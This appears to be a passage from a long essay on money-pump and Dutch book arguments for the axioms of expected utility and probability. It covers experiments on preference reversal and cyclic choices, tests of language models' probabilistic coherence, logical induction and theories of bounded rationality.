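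The second theorem is about Independence, the axiom that anyone who finds A at least as good as B must also find a chance of A at least as good as the same chance of B, provided that they get the same thing otherwise. Suppose someone finds B at least as good as A, but prefers a ticket with a 10% chance of winning A to a ticket with a 10% chance of winning B. They hold the B ticket and pay a cent to exchange it for the A ticket. If that ticket wins, they exchange A for B. Whether or not it wins, they end up with what they would have had without trading, minus a cent. Armstrong calls this a weak money pump, and he shows that people with complete and transitive preferences are immune to it if and only if they satisfy Independence.

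Neither theorem measures how far someone is from satisfying an axiom or how much they could lose as a result. The theorems support the claim in one respect, because people who satisfy the axioms can't lose anything in these ways. But they don't show that someone who comes close to satisfying the axioms will lose less than someone who doesn't.

For strong pumps, a smaller violation doesn't generally mean a smaller possible loss unless the number of trades is limited. The trader can repeat a strong pump until the other person runs out of money or changes their mind, so someone who pays a cent per cycle may eventually lose as much as someone who pays $100. Repeating trades increases the loss from a money pump, just as raising the stakes increases the loss from a Dutch book. The money pump index excludes the effect of repetition by counting each cycle once. The loss from a weak pump is easier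 to limit because the trader needs a new lottery each time.

Armstrong also notes that someone who violates Independence could foresee the second exchange and adjust their choices to behave as if they satisfied the axiom. In the comments, he adds that people do abandon the axioms "and are only moderately exploited", which he takes as a reason to study how people make decisions. People may be only moderately exploited because small violations lead to small losses, but it could equally be because most people never meet a trader who tries to exploit them.

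### Paying to avoid a tiny risk

Continuity is also an axiom of expected utility theory. It requires that if someone prefers A to B and B to C, there is some gamble between A and C that they prefer to B, and another that they like less than B. *Money-Pump Arguments* gives the example of a person who prefers two candy bars to one, and one candy bar to sudden death, but won't accept a risk of death, however small, for the chance of a second candy bar.

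Suppose this person has a gamble that will almost certainly give them two candy bars but carries a tiny risk of death. They would rather have one candy bar for certain than keep this gamble. They would also rather have two candy bars minus a small fee, say ten cents, than one candy bar. So they will pay ten cents to remove the risk, whether it is one in a million or one in a trillion. A trader can therefore collect a fixed fee for a change that will almost certainly make no difference.

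Someone can also violate Continuity in the opposite direction, by preferring any chance, however small, of a wonderful prize to a modest certain gain. A trader can charge this person a fixed fee for an arbitrarily small chance of the prize.

Neither person is exploitable in the strict sense, because each gets something for the money that they wouldn't have had by refusing. To count their choices as irrational, Gustafsson needs a further principle, the Principle of Limit Unexploitability. Roughly, it forbids paying a fixed amount for a change when the exploiter can make the chance that the change matters as small as they like. He concedes that this principle may be less plausible than the one against paying for what one could have kept for free, but he still finds it compelling.

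One could object that if death is infinitely worse than losing a candy bar, it is worth paying ten cents to reduce the risk of death. Gustafsson replies that someone with these preferences should then pay any finite amount for any reduction in the risk, however small, which seems fanatical. He may well be right, but his objection is to how much the person cares about tiny risks, and it would apply even if nobody were selling protection against them.

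The Continuity axiom also shows how little the size of a violation may matter to someone's behaviour. Armstrong didn't need the axiom for either of his theorems after slightly restating Independence, and he remarks in the comments that a continuous theory can usually approximate a discontinuous one as closely as we like. For example, someone who considered death a trillion times as bad as missing out on a candy bar would satisfy the axiom, but would make the same choice as the person who accepts no risk of death at all unless the chance of death was below about one in a trillion.

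## What have violations cost people and language models in practice?

Armstrong thought that people who abandon the axioms are only moderately exploited, but it is hard to find out how much they lose. A bookmaker could take two cents from Ann, whose credences in rain and no rain are both 0.51, by selling her a $1 bet on each, but she loses nothing unless she meets a bookmaker and bets. Many studies show that people break the axioms, and some show that a trader could profit from this, but very few show anyone losing money.

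### People who met a money pump

The best evidence of real losses comes from experiments with bets like these:

- The safer bet has a 35/36 chance of winning $4 and a 1/36 chance of losing $1.
- The riskier bet has an 11/36 chance of winning $16 and a 25/36 chance of losing $1.50.

In 1971, the psychologists Lichtenstein and Slovic found that many people would rather play the safer of two bets but put a higher price on the riskier one, a pattern called preference reversal. In one pair, the bets were worth almost the same on average, $3.86 and $3.85.

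Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig (2016) explain in *How Bad Is Incoherence?* how a trader could exploit incoherence. Suppose someone prices a safer bet at $3 and a riskier one at $5, but prefers the safer one. The trader sells them the riskier bet for $5, exchanges it for the safer bet, and then buys the safer bet back for $3. The person ends up with no bet and $2 less.

This person seems to have cyclic preferences, but the cycle may come only from how they set prices. They value the riskier bet as much as $5, prefer $5 to $3, value the safer bet as much as $3, and prefer the safer bet to the riskier one. However, $5 is the lowest price at which they would sell the riskier bet, and they might not pay that much for it. If their buying price is lower than their selling price, they can refuse the first trade.

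Arkes and colleagues searched 1,036 articles and found only four experiments that tested whether people who reversed their preferences then paid for it. One was *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings* by Chu and Chu (1990). With at most two transactions in which people paid for their reversals, the total number of reversals fell from 39 to 5. In a group with no limit on transactions, it fell from 55 to 1 after three transactions.

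In another of the four, *Rationality spillovers* by Cherry, Crocker and Shogren (2003), people learned more slowly. They reversed their preferences 33% of the time at first, about half as often after three rounds of trading, and less than 5% of the time after nine. In a 2007 experiment by Cherry and Shogren, only 2 of 54 participants still reversed their preferences after three rounds.

The exception is a 1985 experiment by Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien. Reversals were already uncommon, and trading didn't make them less frequent, but the average loss from each one fell by 39%. Since the loss is the gap between the two prices, participants had presumably moved their prices closer together.

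A money pump can work on real people, but usually only for a few rounds. It is less clear what people learn from it. Cherry and colleagues report that their participants stopped reversing their preferences, and that they did so by lowering their stated prices. The improvement carried over to settings without market discipline, even to hypothetical choices. The participants may have noticed a conflict in their preferences and corrected it. Or they may have just learned to name lower prices, which would also have protected them, because the trader profits when people overprice the riskier bet.

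A 2009 experiment by Braga, Humphrey and Starmer fits the second explanation. Market experience eliminated the usual reversal but made the opposite one more common, in which people choose the riskier bet but put a higher price on the safer one. We would expect this if people had learned to lower their price for the riskier bet and had lowered it too far, although the experimenters attributed it to a feature of their procedure.

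People sometimes become more consistent even when nobody exploits them. Cox and Grether (1996) found far fewer preference reversals by the end of five rounds of auctions. But Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2010) found that reversals were just as frequent after six rounds with real money.

### Looking for victims

Arkes and colleagues also looked for people who had lost money through intransitive preferences. They found 107 articles that mentioned both transitivity and either money pumps or Dutch books. None described anyone being continually exploited because of intransitive choices among three or more options. In 2011, they asked a mailing list of about 1,000 researchers for cases in which incoherence had made people poorer, less healthy or less accurate. The researchers suggested ten studies, and only one seemed worth a closer look.

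In that study, by Bonini, Tentori and Osherson, people divided hypothetical bets as if two things were more likely to be true together than one of them alone. Someone who bets like this might pay to exchange a bet on rain for a bet on "rain and wind", which wins only if the bet on rain would have won too. But nobody offered the participants such an exchange.

Arkes and colleagues acknowledge that a lack of evidence for costs doesn't show that there are none. Researchers may consider the costs too obvious to test, or they may have tested for them, found nothing and been unable to publish. The search for money pumps also looked for continual exploitation, which excludes most of the people in the preference reversal experiments because they changed their behaviour after a few losses. The money pump index estimates how much a trader could have taken from supermarket shoppers, but no trader actually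 did this, so the index doesn't provide the missing evidence of costs.

Other studies in the review suggest that coherent people don't do better than incoherent ones. In one, 125 academics, mostly economists, answered questions about a screening test for prostate cancer. There was zero correlation between how consistent their estimates were under Bayes' rule and how well they matched the medical evidence, and the most consistent economist had the least accurate beliefs. In another study of more than 800 people, those who violated expected utility theory and changed their preferences over time earned more on average than those who didn't.

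False beliefs can do far more harm than incoherent ones. Someone with credence 0.99 that HIV does not cause AIDS and 0.01 that it does is coherent. Someone else whose respective credences are 0.01 and 0.999 is incoherent, and a bookmaker could take nearly a cent from them on $1 bets. According to an estimate that Arkes and colleagues cite, about 330,000 people died in South Africa because the government held a belief like the first person's and did not provide timely treatment.

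These examples show that coherence isn't enough for good decisions, which defenders of the axioms can accept. The zero correlation is also compatible with De Bona and Staffel's accuracy result, which compares a person's credences with better ones that person could have had, not with other people's credences.

Becoming coherent takes time and effort. In an example from Arkes and colleagues, a person has 20 beliefs about each of 150 acquaintances, or 3,000 in total, which makes 4,498,500 pairs to check. At one second per pair, this would take about 156 eight-hour days, not the more than six years of working days that they report. That is still a lot of work to avoid losing a few cents to a bookmaker one may never meet. Checking pairs would also miss any conflict among three beliefs that are consistent two at a time.

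### Cycles that serve a goal

Sometimes a cycle of choices gives people exactly what they want. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, describe a fund manager who will reward a broker for choosing a portfolio that makes more money than the alternatives. The portfolios' results are independent of one another:

- Portfolio A pays $4 million with probability 2/3 and $1 million with probability 1/3.
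- Portfolio B pays $3 million for certain.
- Portfolio C pays $5 million with probability 1/3 and $2 million with probability 2/3.

A pays more than B with probability 2/3, and B pays more than C with probability 2/3. But C pays more than A with probability 5/9, because C wins whenever it pays $5 million (probability 1/3) and also when it pays $2 million and A pays $1 million (probability 2/3 × 1/3 = 2/9). The broker therefore has the best chance of the reward in each pair by choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A. A broker who relied on transitivity to choose between A and C would pick A, which is less likely to earn the reward.

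If all three portfolios are available, the broker's best choice is A, which pays the most with probability 4/9, compared with 3/9 for C and 2/9 for B. In Rabinowicz's terms, this is a benign cycle.

It's not obvious that a trader could exploit this broker. Suppose the reward is for beating whichever portfolio the broker last turned down. The broker starts with A and pays small fees to swap A for C, C for B, and B for A. If they had kept A and turned down C, their chance of the reward would have been 4/9. Now they have A after turning down B, so the swaps they paid for have raised their chance to 2/3.

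Suppose instead that the reward is always for beating B. The broker then has a 2/3 chance of winning it with A and only a 1/3 chance with C, so they have no reason to make the first swap. With either reward, A belongs to a cycle only if we ignore which portfolio it has to beat. Someone with the same cyclic preferences who would just receive the portfolio's earnings has no such defence, and would pay three fees to end up with the A they started with.

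Arkes and colleagues give a similar example about an animal trying to survive the winter. It can feed in places that differ in the chances of finding food and of meeting a predator. In a model by Houston, McNamara and Steer, an animal with moderate energy reserves does best to choose place B over A, C over B, and A over C. This would be impossible if each place gave the animal a fixed chance of survival, because A's chance would have to be both lower and higher than C's. The value of feeding in one place must therefore depend on which other place is available, as the broker's chance of a reward does.

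Butler and Pogrebna also tested whether people's own preferences run in circles. They gave 100 students at the University of Warwick eleven sets of three lotteries, one of which was a control. The students chose between each pair in a set, and later made all the same choices again. One set had the same structure as the three portfolios:

- Lottery X pays £15 with probability 2/3 and £3 with probability 1/3.
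- Lottery Y pays £10 for certain.
- Lottery Z pays £27 with probability 1/3 and £5 with probability 2/3.

For this set, 59 students made cyclic choices the first time and 60 did the second time. But all 59 of the first cycles ran opposite to the broker's. These students chose Y over X, Z over Y, and X over Z, each time picking the lottery that was less likely to pay more than the other. Across the ten main sets, cycles in this direction outnumbered the broker's by about 19 to 7, so the broker's goal doesn't explain most of the cycles.

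Overall, 26.5% of the students' patterns of choice in these ten sets were cyclic. This figure alone is weak evidence of cyclic preferences, because two of the eight possible patterns are cycles and random choices would produce one 25% of the time. The 59 and 60 cycles are much stronger evidence, and so are the patterns that students repeated. In 366 of 1,000 cases, a student made the same three choices both times, and 117 of these repeated patterns were cycles. Random choices would have produced about 125 repeated patterns, including about 31 cycles.

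The students seem to have had cyclic preferences, at least among lotteries the experimenters had designed to produce them. But they didn't lose anything, because each student received money for only one randomly chosen question and nobody asked them to pay for a swap.

### Probabilities from language models

Language models, the programs behind chatbots, can state a probability for almost any claim. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) tested whether the probabilities from three models would allow a Dutch book, using 30 sets of questions about future events. Ten sets covered a claim and its negation, ten described the same event in two ways, and ten covered six events, each of which could happen only if the next one did. The table shows some answers from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which received each question in a separate chat.

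| Questions | Probabilities | Certain loss on $1 bets |
|---|---|---|
| Will a Democrat win the 2028 US presidential election? Will someone who is not a Democrat win? | 50% and 55% | $0.05 |
| Will China blockade or quarantine Taiwan before September 2026? Will it not? | 35% and 88% | $0.23 |
| Will conflict between India and Pakistan cause at least 1,000 deaths before 2027? Will the death toll reach four figures? | 3% and 10% | $0.07 |
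| Will Russia control at least 70% of Donbass at the end of October 2026? At least 75%? | 60% and 80% | At least $0.20 |

When models answered each question in a separate chat, nearly every model broke each rule in more than half of the sets. Models did much better when they answered all the questions of a set in the same chat. Gemini broke a rule in 10% of the sets, and Google's Gemma 4 31B in one of 30. The third model, Qwen 2.5 32B, also improved. Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models can apply the rules of probability but have nothing that keeps their answers consistent from one chat to another.

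The results from separate chats are therefore hard to compare with Ann's credences, which she has all at once. The chats are more like Rabinowicz's married couple, who share their money but decide separately. Even if every chat was coherent by itself, a trader could sell one bet in each, and whoever paid for both would lose money.

The test also counts any deviation as a violation, so a model whose answers varied by one percentage point from chat to chat would often fail. Filbry and colleagues chose not to measure the size of violations because a bookmaker can always raise the stakes. But this means that Gemini's five-cent conflict about the election counts the same as its 23-cent conflict about Taiwan, even at equal stakes. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka et al., 2024) had instead scored models' inconsistency by the profit an arbitrageur could make from it.

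In *Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them*, Asher and Bhar (2024) argued that language models are bound to be incoherent. A model generates text by giving a probability to every possible string of words, so the probabilities of "it will rain" and "it will not rain" must add up to less than 1 if any other string has a chance of appearing. They therefore predict that language models "will place pathological bets". But the probability that a model will produce a sentence isn't its credence that the sentence is true. A model can be unlikely to write either sentence and still answer "50%" when asked how likely each is to be true. The later tests show that a model can often keep its stated probabilities consistent within a chat.

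None of these models placed a bet. The closest evidence of an actual loss comes from two games in which Filbry and colleagues tested how well models update their beliefs. In the first, a model had to identify an animal by asking 20 yes-or-no questions. The researchers compared five models with a benchmark that used Bayes' rule to combine a model's own judgements about the answers. Without reasoning (working through a problem in writing before answering), all five models gave the right animal a final probability more than 30 percentage points below the benchmark's. Because the benchmark relied on the models' own judgements, much of the gap seems to come from the models combining those judgements badly.

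In the second game, the models received exact probabilities for the results of experiments on made-up proteins. After one result, Gemma 4 31B gave the most likely protein a probability of 0.643 without reasoning, and the correct 0.967 with reasoning. Without reasoning, it gave the remaining 0.357 to one other protein, so its probabilities added up to 1 and a bookmaker who started betting with it only then couldn't have made a Dutch book against it. But like the science student Fred, the model had changed its credences by the wrong amount, and a bookmaker who knew beforehand how it would change them could have exploited it. Even without a bookmaker, this mistake would make it do worse at the game.

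### What losses can show about the axioms

Gustafsson claims that whether someone is rational can't depend on luck. If so, it doesn't matter how often anyone runs a money pump. The experiments with students can show that people violate the axioms, but not that violating them is irrational. On this view, the lack of victims in the literature doesn't count against the axioms either.

A violation doesn't by itself show that a trader could take someone's money. Someone who names a price for selling the riskier bet but wouldn't buy it at that price may be inconsistent without being exploitable. Similarly, a chatbot may state probabilities without being willing to trade at any price, but Filbry and colleagues assume that a model which gives a claim a probability of 55% should be willing to pay $0.55 for a bet that pays $1 if the claim is true.

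Actual losses matter most to people who accept rational luck. For them, the experiments support the axioms only fairly weakly, because the losses soon stopped and a researcher had to supply the trader. But the losses stopped mainly because people changed their behaviour. If they had kept the same prices and preferences, the trader could have kept taking their money, so the experiments don't show that people lose little money by holding on to inconsistent preferences. Perhaps few people are exploited because they become more consistent once they start to lose money.

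## Can resistance to limited exploiters take the place of the axioms?

People who lost money on their preference reversals soon became more consistent, but no amount of practice could make anyone fully coherent. The axioms require credence 1 in every logical truth, and at least as much confidence in a claim as in anything that implies it. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, apply this to the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows from the axioms of arithmetic, so a coherent person must be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2. Anyone with a computer can look up that digit, but there will always be digits that nobody has calculated.

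### Excusing what the bettor hasn't proved

The philosopher Ellery Eells pointed out in 1990 that a bookmaker who knows the digit can take money from anyone who doesn't, which makes a complete ban on Dutch books implausibly strong. Ian Hacking had written about the problem in 1967. According to Garrabrant and colleagues, he and Eells both wanted to weaken the betting test, and hoped that people who passed the weaker test would still reason well, if not perfectly.

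Hacking's approach applies the rule about implications only after someone has proved the implication in question. The person with credence 0.5 in Fermat's Last Theorem may keep that credence until they learn of the proof. The standard is now whether a bookmaker could exploit someone using only what that person has worked out. The probability axioms describe an ideal person who has worked out everything.

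This excuses ignorance, but it gives little guidance on what to believe before having a proof. Someone could have credence 0.99 that the 10<sup>100</sup>th digit of π is a 9, for no reason, and still pass the test if their other credences fit. Eells found faults in Hacking's solution, and Garrabrant and colleagues call his methods "ultimately unsatisfactory", though they consider their own approach similar in spirit.

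### A market in logical claims

Logical induction limits the bookmaker's computing power. In its setup, a reasoner publishes a price between $0 and $1 each day for every sentence of a formal language. The price is the reasoner's credence in the sentence, and a share in the sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner has to buy or sell shares at that day's prices but can change the prices the next day.

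Meanwhile, a slow process of deduction adds to a list of theorems. On day *n*, for example, the list might contain every theorem of arithmetic that has a proof of at most *n* characters. An assignment of "true" or "false" to every sentence is plausible on a given day if it makes all the listed theorems true and respects the meanings of words like "and", "or" and "not". Some plausible assignments are impossible, but the list doesn't yet rule them out.

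A trader is a program that produces a set of orders each day, which may depend on all the prices so far. It is efficient if the time it needs on day *n* grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*. Let T<sub>i</sub> be its trade on day *i*, including the cash it pays or receives, and let W(T<sub>i</sub>) be the value of that trade under a plausible assignment W. The trader exploits the market if the possible values of its net worth,

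W(T₁ + T₂ + … + Tₙ), for every day *n* and every W that is plausible on that day,

never fall below some fixed amount but eventually exceed any amount we choose. In other words, the trader risks a limited sum for an unlimited possible gain. The logical induction criterion requires that no efficient trader exploits the market, and a series of prices that meets it is a logical inductor.

Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" is always $0.50, and a trader buys one share a day. If the theorem appears on the list on day 10, the trader has risked at most $4.50, and from then on it gains 50 cents a day forever. A trader can also gain from sentences that nobody will ever prove or refute. Suppose it buys ten shares in one such sentence for 20 cents each and ten in another for 30 cents each. If the list later includes the theorem that at least one of the two is true, its $5 of shares are worth at least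 $10 under every plausible assignment.

The criterion allows the reasoner to suffer sure losses, which a ban on Dutch books would not, as long as no efficient trader's gains grow without limit. But it is stricter than such a ban in another way, because a trader can exploit the reasoner without being certain of any gain, provided that its possible gains are unlimited and its possible losses are limited.

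### One trader at work

Suppose a trader buys both a claim and its negation whenever their prices add up to less than $0.95. Exactly one of them is true under every plausible assignment, so the pair is worth $1 as soon as the trader buys it, even if nobody can prove either one. The trader is guaranteed to gain more than five cents on each pair.

Traders' orders have to vary continuously with the prices, so this trader can't jump from buying nothing to buying a whole share. It can start buying when the prices total $0.95 and increase its order steadily as the total falls, until it buys one share of each at $0.94 or less.

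| Day | Price of the claim | Price of its negation | Total | Pairs bought | Trader's gain so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.40 | $0.50 | $0.90 | 1 | 10 cents |
| 2 | $0.45 | $0.49 | $0.94 | 1 | 16 cents |
| 3 | $0.465 | $0.48 | $0.945 | ½ | 18.75 cents |
| 4 | $0.48 | $0.49 | $0.97 | 0 | 18.75 cents |

If the total kept returning to $0.94 or less, the trader would gain at least six cents each time, without limit, and its net worth would never fall below zero. The trader needs almost no computing power, so in a logical inductor the total can be that low on only finitely many days. This trader wouldn't buy at a total of $0.97, but a similar one that starts buying at $0.99 would. Other traders sell both shares when the total is above $1. If any gap, however small, kept reappearing, some trader would get rich from it, so the total has to approach $1. If Ann kept her two prices of $0.51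 forever, she would fail the test, even though she loses only two cents on each pair of shares.

The trader can bet on a different claim each day, as long as a fast program can list the claims. So once *n* is large enough, the prices of the *n*th claim and its negation must add up to almost $1 on day *n* itself.

Trading on a connection that needs a proof is riskier. Suppose a slow program always prints 0, 1 or 2, but the only way to prove this for a given input is to run the program on it. If the prices of the three possible results add up to less than $0.95, a trader can buy a share in each. But until the program finishes, all three shares are worthless under some plausible assignments. A trader that bought a new set every day could have an unlimited amount at risk, so it should wait for each proof before buying again. It still gains at least five cents per set, so it would exploit the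 market if such gaps kept appearing. For large *n*, the three prices for the *n*th input must therefore add up to almost $1 by day *n*, even if the program would take a million years to finish.

### How the algorithm resists every trader

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer can produce prices that meet the criterion. Their algorithm makes a list that includes every efficient trader by pairing each possible program with each possible time limit of the right kind. It ignores a program on any day when the program exceeds its limit. On day *n*, the algorithm considers the first *n* traders on the list.

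Next, the algorithm makes copies of each trader with different budgets. One copy can lose at most $1, another at most $2, and so on. The algorithm scales down any order that could make a copy lose more than its budget under some plausible assignment. A trader that exploits the market risks only a limited sum, so at least one of its copies has a budget large enough that its orders are never scaled down.

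The algorithm then multiplies the orders of the *k*th trader with a budget of *b* dollars by 2<sup>−k−b</sup> and adds all these weighted orders together. With these weights, the combined trader can never lose more than $2. But if any single copy could make unlimited gains, so could the combined trader, because a fixed fraction of an unlimited gain is still unlimited.

Finally, the algorithm looks for prices at which the combined trader gains almost nothing. A rule that raises the price of every share the combined trader would buy and lowers the price of every share it would sell, within the limits of $0 and $1, shows that such prices exist. Because the orders vary continuously with the prices, Brouwer's fixed point theorem guarantees that the rule leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the combined trader buys shares only for $1, sells them only for $0, and doesn't trade any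 others, so it can't gain under any assignment. The algorithm searches for prices close enough to these that the gain on day *n* is at most 2<sup>−n</sup> dollars. Over all days, the combined trader gains less than $1, so it doesn't exploit the market, and neither does any trader on the list.

Without continuity, there might be no such prices. For example, a sentence could be true if and only if its own price is below 50 cents. A trader that bought at any price below 50 cents and sold at any other price would then profit whatever the price was. If the trader's orders have to vary continuously with the price, it neither buys nor sells at some price between those where it buys and those where it sells.

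### What follows from the criterion

Garrabrant and colleagues designed the algorithm to meet only two conditions, that a computer can run it and that efficient traders can't exploit it. They then derived many other properties, often by describing a trader that would get rich if the property failed.

The price of every sentence eventually settles down, because such a trader could exploit a price that didn't. If a price kept falling below 40 cents and then rising above 60 cents, the trader could buy a share at each low and sell it at the next high. It would gain at least 20 cents per round and never have more than 40 cents at risk.

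The prices also settle on values that obey the probability axioms. Suppose that two claims, A and B, can't both be true, but the price of "A or B" settles ten cents below the sum of their prices. A trader waits until someone has proved that the claims exclude each other and the prices have almost settled. Then, every day, it buys a share in "A or B" and sells one share in A and one in B. The payoffs cancel, as they did in the Dutch book about the two horses, and the trader gains almost ten cents a day. Similar traders force the price of every theorem towards $1 and the price of every refutable sentence towards $0.

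The prices also reflect patterns long before anyone can prove the claims. If a fast program writes down one theorem a day, the price of the *n*th theorem on day *n* approaches $1, however long its proof is. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who checked enough of Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproven results to start trusting the rest. And if distant digits of π are hard to predict, the price of the claim that such a digit is a 7 approaches ten cents. The person who was almost sure of a 9 got no such guidance from Hacking's test.

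The criterion even rules out some credences that the probability axioms allow. Suppose nobody can prove or refute some sentence, but its price keeps falling towards zero. A trader with $1 can spend 50 cents on a share, then 25 cents on another, halving the amount each time. It never risks more than its dollar, but if the sentence is true, it will own an unlimited number of shares worth $1 each. The price therefore can't approach zero. A coherent person can have credence 0 in such a sentence without being open to a Dutch book, because a trader that buys these shares isn't certain to gain.

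### No guarantee for any particular day

The criterion doesn't constrain the prices on any single day. We could take a logical inductor and set every price to zero on day 23, so that a trader could buy a claim and its negation for nothing and be certain of $1. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the result would still be a logical inductor, because changing the prices on finitely many days doesn't affect whether the criterion is met.

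We also can't calculate in general how long to wait for good prices. Suppose a program could compute, for any sentence and any level below $1, such as $0.99, a day after which the sentence's price will stay above that level if the sentence is a theorem. We could then find out whether a given sentence is a theorem by searching for a proof and, at the same time, for a day on which the price is too low for a theorem. But no program can decide which sentences are theorems of a theory that can describe arbitrary computations.

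The algorithm is far too slow to use because it finds each day's prices by brute force and must consider more traders every day. Garrabrant and colleagues describe it as "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) adds that the theory sets no upper limit on what a bounded reasoner can do and gives no usable estimate of how much computation it will need. Interest in the approach has continued, however. *Math for AI safety* (2026) presents logical induction as one answer to how agents should assign something like probabilities to statements they have neither proved nor refuted.

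No computable method can provide everything we might want. If its credences approach coherence, it can't also guarantee that its credence in every true claim about all numbers will approach 1 as it checks more cases.

### Gambles that are too hard to check

Benavoli and colleagues limit what the agent has to recognise. In the standard theory of desirable gambles, Alice must accept every gamble that can't lose. This is easy to check for a coin toss, but a gamble may depend on quantities with infinitely many possible values. Suppose a gamble pays 4*x*⁴ + 4*x*³*y* − 3*x*²*y*² + 5*y*⁴ units of utility, where *x* and *y* could be any numbers. It isn't obvious that this is never negative, but it equals

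(2*x*² − 2*y*² + *xy*)² + (*y*² + 2*xy*)²,

and squares are never negative, so Alice should accept.

Deciding whether a polynomial gamble can lose is NP-hard in general, but one can search efficiently for a way to write it as a sum of squares. Benavoli and colleagues therefore require Alice to accept only the gambles she can efficiently check, such as sums of squares. They call this bounded rationality, Herbert Simon's term, and show that it can approximate the standard theory. Unlike logical induction, their theory specifies which gambles Alice should accept now, not only in the long run.

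The approximation can be poor, though. The polynomial *x*⁴*y*² + *x*²*y*⁴ − 3*x*²*y*² + 1 is never negative but isn't a sum of squares. Adding a constant doesn't make it one, because no sum of squares with these powers can have a negative *x*²*y*² term. If Alice could recognise only sums of squares, she could refuse this gamble even if someone added a million to every payoff. No set of probability functions would justify that, because each of them gives the gamble an expected value of at least zero.

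Refusing a gamble that can't lose doesn't expose Alice to a sure loss. But checking whether the gambles she has accepted add up to a sure loss is the same kind of problem as recognizing that a gamble can't lose, so she could miss a sure loss. A bookmaker limited to the same checks could miss it too, and then neither of them could tell that her gambles conflict.

This approach fits easily with the inconsistency view. *Bernstein's socks and polynomial-time provable coherence* (2019) treats accepting gambles like accepting premises. Alice's choices commit her to further gambles, and she is irrational if any of them is certain to lose. Someone with limited computing power would then be at fault only for a conflict that has a short enough proof, whether or not a bookmaker could profit from it.

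### From beliefs to choices

Combining a logical inductor's credences with the usual rule of maximising expected utility fails, because the agent also needs to judge what would happen if it chose options that it won't choose. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) gives an example in which a program chooses between two boxes. The first contains 50 cents, and the second contains $1 if the program is going to choose the first and nothing otherwise. If the program knew which box it would choose, it could work out that the other was better, so no program can know its own choice in advance and also choose the better box.

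Their theory avoids the problem by asking only how an agent learns from the rewards it actually receives. The agent faces an endless series of choices, and each time it picks an option and estimates the reward, which is between 0 and 1. It also has a list of hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a certain reward. The agent has to meet two conditions:

- In the long run, its estimates are not higher on average than its rewards.
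- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent has to keep testing it by following its recommendation. The agent may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if the rewards in these tests fall short of its promises by a total that grows without limit.

Suppose one option always pays a distant binary digit of π (0 or 1), and the other pays a known amount that changes each time. One hypothesis recommends the known amount and promises exactly that. This promise is always correct, so the agent's estimate can fall below it only finitely many times. Another hypothesis recommends the digit and promises 0.49. If the digits are unpredictable, they average 0.5, and the tests won't give the agent a reason to reject this hypothesis. The agent's estimates must therefore be at least as high as both promises, and its average reward must match its estimates. If the list also includes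 promises closer to 0.5, such as 0.499, the agent can meet these requirements only by learning to take the digit when the known amount is below 0.5 and the known amount when it is above.

Oesterheld and colleagues construct such an agent by holding an auction among hypotheses before each choice. The highest bidder determines the agent's choice, pays its bid and receives the reward. Hypotheses that bid too much run out of money, but each receives a small allowance, so they will eventually get another chance.

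They prove that if an efficient program can always identify an option that guarantees some minimum reward, the agent's average reward will eventually be at least as high as the average of those minimums. They interpret this as protection against schemes for extracting money. If the agent can keep its money by refusing a set of bets, it will learn not to lose money on average. In the two-box example, it will learn to take the 50 cents almost every time.

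This guarantee is weaker than the one logical inductors offer because it only concerns averages. A bookmaker could take a cent from the agent on days 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on forever, and the average loss per day would still approach zero. The theory also has no counterpart to the result that logical inductors' prices approach coherent probabilities. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether a modified criterion would imply such a result.

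### Which exploiters count?

Every set of prices passes the logical induction test if there are no traders, but no computable set passes if every computable trader is admitted. Given computable prices, there is a sentence for each day that is true if and only if its own price that day is below 50 cents. A trader with unlimited time could run the reasoner's program in advance to find out the price, then buy a share if the price is below 50 cents and sell one otherwise. If it waited for each sentence to be proved or refuted before trading again, it would gain at least 50 cents per trade and never have more than 50 cents at risk.

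A logical inductor avoids this because efficient traders don't have time to calculate its prices in advance, so it needs more computing power than they do. Oesterheld and colleagues similarly prove that, except in trivial cases, an agent of their kind that gives a fair test to every hypothesis within some time limit can't itself run within that limit. Any single trader is at a disadvantage if the market can predict it. *Computable Countermarkets and the Limits of Universal Trading* (2026) proves that for every computable trader, some computable series of prices moves against every position it takes.

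Garrabrant and colleagues chose a polynomial time limit partly for convenience, because it makes the proofs easier. They note that a stricter limit would give faster but "dumber" inductors. The choice greatly affects which patterns the prices reflect, but it matters less for the axioms, because almost any reasonable class of traders would include the ones that force the prices towards coherent values. Those traders wait until a certain day and then repeat one simple trade.

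A more important assumption, which the original Dutch book argument shares, is that the reasoner buys and sells at the same price. Without it, someone could buy at $0.40 and sell at $0.60 forever, and their prices would never have to approach a single probability.

One could justify excluding powerful traders on the grounds that they know more than the reasoner, like a bookmaker who has already seen the race. This seems right, but it doesn't justify excluding traders who know only as much as the reasoner, and no computable reasoner can resist all traders with the same computing power. The exploitability view would therefore have to excuse some losses to equals as well.

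It is also hard to justify the criterion by the losses it prevents. A reasoner with $100 could go bankrupt on the first day and still meet the criterion, which permits any finite loss. Garrabrant and colleagues support the criterion partly by its similarity to the ban on Dutch books and partly by the good properties that follow from it. One of those properties is coherence in the limit, so someone who accepts the criterion because of those properties can't also use it as independent support for the axioms.

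The traders make more sense as a way of searching for mistakes. The algorithm simulates them, so nobody outside it has to place a bet. Each trader represents a pattern that a reasoner with enough time could have noticed, and if the trader profits, the prices don't yet reflect that pattern. This interpretation is close to the inconsistency view, except that the reasoner is at fault only if the mistakes continue indefinitely.

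### Is there a similar argument for transitivity?

All three theories produce transitive preferences, but only because they assume something that already guarantees transitivity. A logical inductor gives each share a numerical price, so if it prices A above B and B above C, it prices A above C, even on a day when its prices are badly incoherent.

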